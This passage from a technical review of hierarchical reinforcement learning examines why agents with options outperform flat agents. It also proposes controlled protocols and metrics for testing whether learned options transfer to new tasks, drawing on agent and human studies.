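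Nachum and colleagues then built two agents without a hierarchy that explored in a similar way. One switched at random between a policy trained to solve the task and a policy trained to reach random positions. The other trained five policies on the task and picked one at random every few steps, much like an agent with five options and no learned selector. Each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Both usually did better when they kept to a policy for several steps, so commitment did help, but by improving exploration.

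These controls still contain several policies, so they are not flat in every sense. When Nachum and colleagues combined the policies into one network with several outputs, both the hierarchical and non-hierarchical agents performed worse, so using separate networks helped in itself. Nachum and colleagues did not test transfer, so their results do not show whether any of the policies would have been useful in a new task.

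A fault in the training method can also hide a benefit of hierarchy. *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2020) points out that option-critic's gradients assume separate parameters for the selector, the options and the termination functions, although deep versions share most of them. The corrected update trains the selector mainly in states where an option is likely to stop. The correction makes almost no difference if options stop at every step. But in three Atari games, agents with the old update became unstable as a growing penalty for stopping made the options longer, while agents with the new one mostly did not. With a fixed penalty, the corrected agents scored 128.0 in Tutankham after 25 million steps, compared with 0.8 for the old ones. An experimenter using the old update could easily have concluded that long options don't work.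 Riemer and colleagues also warn that the flat agents' scores they quote come from different implementations and training times, so their results can't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

### What has changed since 2025

Recent results suggest that exploration doesn't fully explain why hierarchical agents do better. In offline learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and collects no new experience, so exploration can't help it. Yet *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) reports that, when controlling a four-legged robot in a large maze, a hierarchical method reached its goal in 90% of attempts, compared with 16% for a flat method.

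Part of the reason is that distant goals make actions hard to compare. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and a wrong move leaves the agent two steps further from the goal than a right one. If the goal is five steps away after the right move, the two moves differ in value by $0.99^5 - 0.99^7$, or about 0.019. If it is 300 steps away, they differ by only about 0.001. An error of 0.005 in the value estimates would be harmless in the first case but could easily make the wrong move look better in the second. A hierarchical agent avoids this problem by judging each action against a nearby subgoal. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) makes a similar argument, and adds that the mapping from states to actions is usually simpler for a nearby goal than for a distant one.

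Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by using subgoals to judge which actions were good while training a flat policy. Its success rate rose to 55%, still well short of 90%. They attributed the remaining gap to the choice of training examples, because a recorded action is more likely to be a good way to reach a place the robot got to soon afterwards than a good way to reach a distant goal. They then trained a flat policy to imitate a second policy that aimed at nearby subgoals. Across 20 sets of recordings, this flat policy matched or outperformed existing methods, including hierarchical ones, which showed that the hierarchy had made learning easier but the finished agent did not need one.

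Kobayashi and colleagues found a related difference in agents that learn by trial and error. Some of the methods they compared with their own succeeded fairly often early in training, so these methods had explored well enough to find the reward. But they failed to build on those successes, while the agent that acted through learned subgoal controllers did. This suggests that hierarchy helps with credit assignment, separately from any benefit to exploration.

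Extra capacity now looks less likely as a general explanation for why hierarchical agents do better. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. On the harder version of a block-pushing task, a flat model with 44 million parameters succeeded 17% of the time, and enlarging it to 98 million lowered this to 15%. A hierarchical model with 94 million parameters succeeded 61% of the time. On a maze task, the same three models succeeded 63%, 59% and 83% of the time. Comparing the hierarchical model with a flat one of similar size is the right control for capacity, but these agents plan with a learned model, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned options.

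Letting each option run until it stops can also hurt performance. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. A trained agent may be unable to drop an option that has become a bad choice, which the paper calls execution suboptimality. The selector may also have learned to make choices that are best only if options can't be interrupted, which is called policy suboptimality.

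In a small grid that was solved exactly, a selector trained to let each option finish (call-and-return) took 12 steps on average. The same selector took 11 steps when it could choose an option at every step, and 8 after it was retrained to act that way. But the retrained selector took 14 steps when it had to let each option finish. A fair test of commitment therefore has to vary commitment separately in training and in the final evaluation.

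In one experiment, option-critic agents learned eight options in four rooms, where moves slipped a third of the time. Trained agents took 28.9 steps when they let options finish and 23.4 when they could choose again at every step. Agents that collected experience with full-length options, but learned values for choosing at every step, took 16.8. With random jumps, the corresponding figures were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1. These results suggest that committing to an option helps agents gather experience but hinders them afterwards. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* is consistent with commitment being a hindrance after learning. Its agents keep an option only while it is clearly better than the alternatives. In the Pinball maze, they succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes after the goal moved, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed switching cost.

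The first half is harder to reconcile with the September study. In the October experiments, agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse than the others. In September, agents whose options always stopped had done just as well, or better when they had eight options and the goal reward. The two studies use nearly the same grid, so the difference probably comes from details of the learning method. For example, at least one of the October methods includes a deliberation term in its termination update, which could keep options running long enough for commitment to matter. Running both sets of agents with the same code and recording how long their options last would help settle this.

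The October study also found that flat agents failed to learn its tasks, but they may have needed more exploration rather than a hierarchy. In the September study, a single option also failed without enough exploration, then solved four rooms once it took random actions in a tenth of its steps. Giving the flat agents in four rooms the same exploration would show whether they needed options.

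## Testing whether options transfer to new tasks

A transfer test should show whether an agent's options speed up learning on a new task. Earlier training can also help the agent in ways unrelated to its options, so the test has to measure the effect of the options separately from these other benefits.

### A protocol with frozen options

The experimenter first sets aside some tasks that need the same behaviours as the training tasks but in other places and at other stages, as in a crossed task design. The test then has four steps:

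1. Train the agent on the original tasks and stop at a checkpoint chosen in advance.
2. Freeze the options, including their termination functions and every layer of the network that they use.
3. Train a new selector, starting from random parameters, on each held-out task.
4. Train the comparison agents on the same tasks, with the same number of steps and random seeds.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In the Atari version of option-critic, Bacon and colleagues gave the options, their termination functions and the selector a shared layer of 512 units. Training a new selector through that layer changes the input to the options, so their behaviour changes even though their own weights stay fixed. Giving the new selector a separate network avoids this.

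The experimenter also has to decide whether the selector can choose primitive actions. Excluding them prevents the agent from solving a task that its options don't cover, but if they are included, the agent may solve the task without using its options. It is best to run both versions and record how often the selector picks an option.

| Comparison agent | What it keeps from earlier training | What the comparison measures |
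|---|---|---|
| New flat agent | Nothing | The benefit of all earlier training |
| Fine-tuned flat agent | A flat policy trained on the same original tasks | The advantage of hierarchy over ordinary transfer |
| Old encoder with fresh option heads | The features, but not the options | What the options add to the features |
| Options from unrelated tasks | Options that learned other behaviours | The benefit of having any options at all |

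The third comparison keeps the encoder frozen and trains new option heads from scratch. An option's head is the part of the network that turns the encoder's features into actions. Committing to almost any behaviour for several steps can help an agent explore, so the unrelated options should match the original ones in number and typical duration.

### What to measure

Let $J_A(n)$ be the average return of agent $A$ after $n$ training steps on the new task, and let $J_0(n)$ be the same for a new flat agent. Four measures are useful:

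- The initial gain is $J_A(0) - J_0(0)$.
- The number of steps to a threshold, $N_A(\theta)$, is the smallest $n$ for which $J_A(n) \ge \theta$.
- The final performance is $J_A(N)$, where $N$ is the number of steps allowed.
- Negative transfer occurs when earlier training makes any of these worse, for example when $N_A(\theta) > N_0(\theta)$.

A new selector chooses options at random, so even an excellent set of options may give almost no initial gain. A fine-tuned flat agent starts with a complete policy, so its initial gain is hard to compare with that of the frozen options.

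The measures can also give conflicting results. Suppose the shortest path on a new map takes 20 steps, but the best path possible with the frozen options takes 30. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best return with the options is $0.99^{29}$, or about 0.75, compared with 0.83 for the shortest path. An agent using the options might reach a threshold of 0.7 long before a new flat agent does, but it will never reach 0.8. The experimenter should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results and publish the whole learning curve.

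The time allowed for each task also matters. *Optimal Options for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Under Time Constraints* (2020) describes a direct search for the best set of options, which differed significantly depending on how long the agent had to learn each task. A set that looks poor after 10,000 steps may look good after 100,000, or vice versa.

### A threefold saving that owes little to the options

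Suppose that agents need the following numbers of steps to reach a return of 0.8 on new key-and-door maps:

| Agent | Steps to threshold |
|---|---|
| New flat agent | 120,000 |
| Fine-tuned flat agent | 45,000 |
| Old encoder with fresh option heads | 42,000 |
| Frozen options with a new selector | 40,000 |

The agent with frozen options learns three times as fast as one that starts from scratch, so an engineer with many new maps to solve would be right to use it. If its original training took a million steps, saving 80,000 steps per map would make up for that training by the thirteenth map.

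But the agent that kept only the encoder saved 78,000 of those 80,000 steps. Keeping the options as well reduced the total from 42,000 to 40,000, about 5%. Most of the benefit came from the encoder's features, which already distinguished things like keys and walls. Comparing the frozen options only with a new flat agent would make the whole benefit appear to come from the options.

Even the 5% difference could be noise. If the number of steps varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6,000, and there are ten runs per agent, the 95% interval for the 2,000-step difference is roughly −3,300 to 7,300. It would take about 70 runs per agent for the interval to exclude zero. If an agent given options from unrelated tasks also took 40,000 steps, the advantage would not depend on what the original options had learned.

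Even with this result, the options could still be skills. In option-critic's Atari network, each option's policy is just a linear function of the shared features followed by a softmax. The encoder learned those features while the options were training, so it may already contain much of the learned behaviour, leaving fresh heads with little to learn. One way to check is to attach fresh heads to an encoder from a flat agent trained on the same tasks. Another is to give each option more layers of its own, as *Flexible Option Learning* did in one experiment, so that the control replaces more of the learned behaviour.

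The new maps may also be too easy to show how useful the options are. If fresh heads can learn to fetch a key in a few thousand steps, an old key-fetching option can save at most that many steps. It might save far more in a task that gives no reward until the agent has opened five doors.

### Option-critic and the moved goal

The best-known transfer result for option-critic is Bacon and colleagues' four-rooms experiment. The goal was in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random cell in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two flat agents, one using an actor-critic method and the other SARSA, a standard method for learning action values.

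The options seem to have kept learning after the goal moved, because the published algorithm updates the intra-option policies and termination functions at every step and the paper does not mention freezing them. The experiment therefore shows, like Kamat and Precup's tests, that the whole agent adapts faster, not that it reuses its old options.

The layout of the rooms suggests that at least some options had to change. Episodes started in random cells, so the agent had learned to leave the lower right room through the east doorway. Once the goal was inside that room, an option that always headed for the doorway would have led the agent the wrong way. The agent had much less to relearn in the upper right room, because the route to the new goal still went through the same doorway. But a flat agent could also have kept that part of its policy.

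Redundant coverage might also explain the faster recovery. The flat actor-critic agent used the same temperature of 0.001 that left Liu and Jing's options stuck on wrong actions, and it had no options to switch between.

Copying each agent at episode 1,000 would help separate these explanations. One copy would continue as before, a second would freeze its options and train only a new selector, and a third would replace its options with untrained ones. If the copy with frozen options recovered as fast as the first, the old options would be enough for the new task. If the copy with untrained options also recovered as fast, the old options would not have been necessary.

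*Flexible Option Learning* contains both kinds of experiment in the same four rooms. Its method updates every relevant option at each step, instead of only the one that is running. In one test, the agent learned only the values of fixed hallway options that people had designed. In the other, the agent learned everything from scratch and the goal moved halfway through training. The method matched option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes, but again the options could change after the move.

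In the same paper's experiments with simulated robots, the new method produced options that lasted for many steps mainly after the task had changed. An experimenter who looked only at the end of training could easily mistake options learned for the new task for ones carried over from the old one. Results also depended on the choice of new task. A flat agent recovered well in the easier of two visual mazes, but the hierarchical agents adapted better in the harder one.

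### Different ways to reuse the same options

Freezing the options gives a clear test of transfer, but it limits the agent to what those options can already do. Fine-tuning removes this limit, but it can destroy a useful behaviour before the agent finds any reward in the new task.

*SkillS* (Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) used frozen skills to gather experience for a new flat policy. A scheduler, acting as a selector, chooses which skill to run and for how many steps. The new policy learns from every recorded step, whichever skill produced it. The scheduler can also choose the new policy, and usually does so more often as that policy improves. In the final test, the new policy controls the agent alone.

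Vezzani and colleagues tested skill transfer with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block, stack it on another, build a pyramid, and make a stack of three. Each harder task came with skills from easier ones, and the robot received a reward only for success. One agent used a scheduler to choose among the skills. Others were given the same skills but fine-tuned them, kept them frozen and mixed them with a new component, imitated them, or were penalized for departing from them. Only the agent with the scheduler learned consistently across the tasks. The others had trouble learning to stack even with a lifting skill, so testing any one of them alone could have suggested that lifting doesn't help with stacking.

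The difference seems to come mainly from the ability to keep to one skill for many steps. When the agents had a single skill that almost solved the stacking task, all the methods did about equally well. When they had several imperfect skills, only the agent with this ability learned anything. What the skills did also mattered, because the scheduler's agent learned nothing when it had only irrelevant ones, such as reaching for the wrong block. This result is much like the control with options from unrelated tasks, and it shows that not just any set of extended behaviours would have been enough.

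After training, the new policy performed better alone than the scheduler did, even though the scheduler could use that policy. It outperformed a scheduler limited to the old skills by even more. Frozen options can therefore be very useful for finding a solution without being good enough to be part of it, so the final performance of an agent restricted to them may understate their value. But the new policy's high score doesn't show that any of the old skills works reliably in the new task.

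A large library of options creates a different problem, because the selector has to find the few that the task requires. In the crafting game that Chauhan and colleagues used, each task required collecting three objects and then going to a workshop. A selector with only the four necessary options learned to do this almost perfectly. With one irrelevant option added, it failed to find the best policy in some tasks. With two, it completed only a small fraction of tasks, and with all 501 options it completed none.

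The search grows quickly with the number of options. If the agent can collect the objects in any order, six sequences of four options complete the task. A selector choosing at random from four options would pick one of these sequences with probability $6/4^4$, or 2.3%. With six options, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and with 501, to about one in ten billion. The selector could make up to ten choices per episode, so its actual chances were somewhat better.

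Their method, Option-Indexed Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning, narrows the choice before the selector starts to learn. A network turns the objects present at the start into a list of numbers $\mathbf{q}$, and each option $i$ has a learned list $\mathbf{e}_i$ of the same length. The probability that the option is relevant is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{e}_j}},$$

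and the agent keeps the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to more than 0.9. On recipes that it had not seen in training, it fetched an average of only 0.07 unnecessary options and missed 0.01 necessary ones. The selector then earned an average reward of about 0.99 out of 1.

The options were the same with and without retrieval, so the failure with the full library came from the selector's search. The effect was unusually severe in this game, where episodes were short and collecting an unnecessary object carried a penalty. In a simulated kitchen with 43 options, adding five irrelevant ones slowed learning but hardly affected the final reward. The game's options were already trained and the kitchen's were hand-written rules, so these experiments test how well an agent can find good options rather than whether it can learn them.

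An agent may fail to transfer a good option because it never learns to select that option, because fine-tuning destroys the option, or because the agent cannot keep executing it for long enough. The experimenter should check for these problems by forcing the agent to execute the option in the new task before concluding that the option itself does not transfer.

### New orders and planning

A new task may require familiar behaviours in an unfamiliar order, and options that work separately can fail when one follows another. Suppose that, under forced execution, the blue option succeeds from 90% of its usual starting states, and the orange option succeeds from 90% of its own. If blue leaves the agent in states that are no harder for orange than orange's usual starting states, the two should succeed in sequence about $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time. A rate of 30% would suggest that blue tends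 to end in states from which orange fails.

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach et al., 2026) provides a clear example of this problem. It introduces AgentOWL, an agent that learns options together with a model of their effects. Each option aims at a goal, such as touching a particular object, and can call on options learned earlier. The agent can then plan by predicting what would happen if it ran one option after another.

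Researchers tested an agent in the game Private Eye, which always starts in the same state. When they moved the player to a new start, the agent reached three previously mastered goals in only 2%, 1% and 26% of episodes. They then gave the agent one more option, which took the player from the new start back to the original one, and it reached all three goals in all 100 episodes without further training on them.

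This is an impressive demonstration of recombination, but the old options did poorly as reusable skills. They worked perfectly once the agent had returned to familiar states, but rarely before that. An engineer could still reuse them by adding options that lead from new starting points to old ones, though each new starting point might need its own added option.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested a new combination of positions in a block-stacking task. The red and green blocks could each start in one of four positions, which gives 16 layouts, and the agent trained on all but one. One option learned to lift the red block from any of its four positions, and another learned to place it on the green block in any of its four. Together they succeeded in all 100 episodes on the held-out layout, while a flat agent's success rate fell from 96% on familiar layouts to 73%. Each policy had its own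 weights, so a shared encoder can't explain the difference. But the agent had seen every position before, and the test used only one new layout, so the result is better evidence that options can be recombined than that they work in new positions.

The model of the options' effects can also cause a transfer test to fail. If $f(s)$ lists which goals state $s$ satisfies, AgentOWL predicts the list $f'$ that will hold when option $o$ ends. It then fills in the rest of the state from its past experience:

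$$\Pr(s' \mid s, o) \approx \sum_{f'} \Pr(f' \mid s, o)\, w(s' \mid f'),$$

where $w(s' \mid f')$ is the estimated probability of the full state $s'$ given that list. In the key-and-door grid, the model might correctly predict that blue will end with the key in hand and the door open, then place the agent beside the door's old position. On a new map, the agent could make a bad plan from that prediction even if blue worked well. Running blue and comparing the actual result with the predicted one would show which was at fault.

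A model can also be useful without the original options. Piriyakulkij and colleagues kept AgentOWL's model but reset all its option policies to random weights, then trained the agent only to reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Many of the options along the route to the key became much more reliable, while those elsewhere stayed poor. A planning agent with the old model and reset options is therefore a useful control, much like an old encoder with new heads.

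### A design that tests for helpful and harmful transfer

In *Temporal and State Abstractions for Efficient Learning, Transfer, and Composition in Humans*, Xia and Collins (2021) ran a similar test on people. They designed tasks in which reusing an old option would help in one part and cause mistakes in another, so a person who reuses it should show both effects.

*Mathematical Modeling of Human Learning and Decision Making* (Xia, 2021) describes the task. In each trial, a participant saw a circle or a square and had to find which of four keys was correct. A diamond or a triangle then appeared, and the participant had to find the correct key for that shape too. The correct key for the second shape depended on the first shape, so it made sense to learn one two-step option for the circle and another for the square.

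Participants alternated between two sets of correct keys over six blocks of trials. Block 7 combined the circle's option from one set with the square's option from the other. Participants who expected the usual pairing would make mistakes on the first shape but could reuse what they knew for the second. Block 8 kept the first keys from a familiar set but changed the second ones, so participants who completed an old option would press the wrong key.

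The results from 25 students mostly fit these predictions. In block 7, they needed more attempts than before on the first shape, but only slightly more on the second. In block 8, they had no extra difficulty with the first shape but needed more attempts on the second. On their first attempt at that second shape, they did worse than chance, which is hard to explain unless they were applying something they had learned earlier.

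However, the number of attempts could not show what participants were reusing, because a model that learned options and a model that reused separate rules for each step both matched it. But only the model with options reproduced a mistake participants often made in block 8, which was to press the key that would have completed the old two-step option.

The effects were less consistent in a larger online group, where Xia analysed 55 of 116 participants after excluding those who had not learned the task well enough. The remaining participants again had trouble with the second shape in block 8 and tended to finish the old option. But block 7 did not slow them down on the first shape, so the evidence that people reuse whole two-step options is stronger than the evidence that they expect those options in familiar pairs.

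An experimenter could use the same idea with the blue option. In the helpful version, the agent must take a key to a locked door on a new map. In the harmful version, it must take the key to a chest instead, and the door leads nowhere. If blue is a skill for fetching keys and opening doors, an agent that reuses it should often take the key to the door first, wherever the key and the door are. If blue is only a memorised route, the agent should head for the place where the key used to be. A new agent should have no tendency to do either.

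When options can keep learning, the experimenter should also return the agent to the original task after the new one. Li, Xia and colleagues (2022) did this with 228 people in *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer*. When the correct keys changed, participants needed about 0.3 more presses per trial on the second shape, but they did as well as before once the old keys returned. They had apparently learned new options without overwriting the old ones. If an agent solves the chest task but can no longer open the original door, it has probably changed the blue option into a different one.
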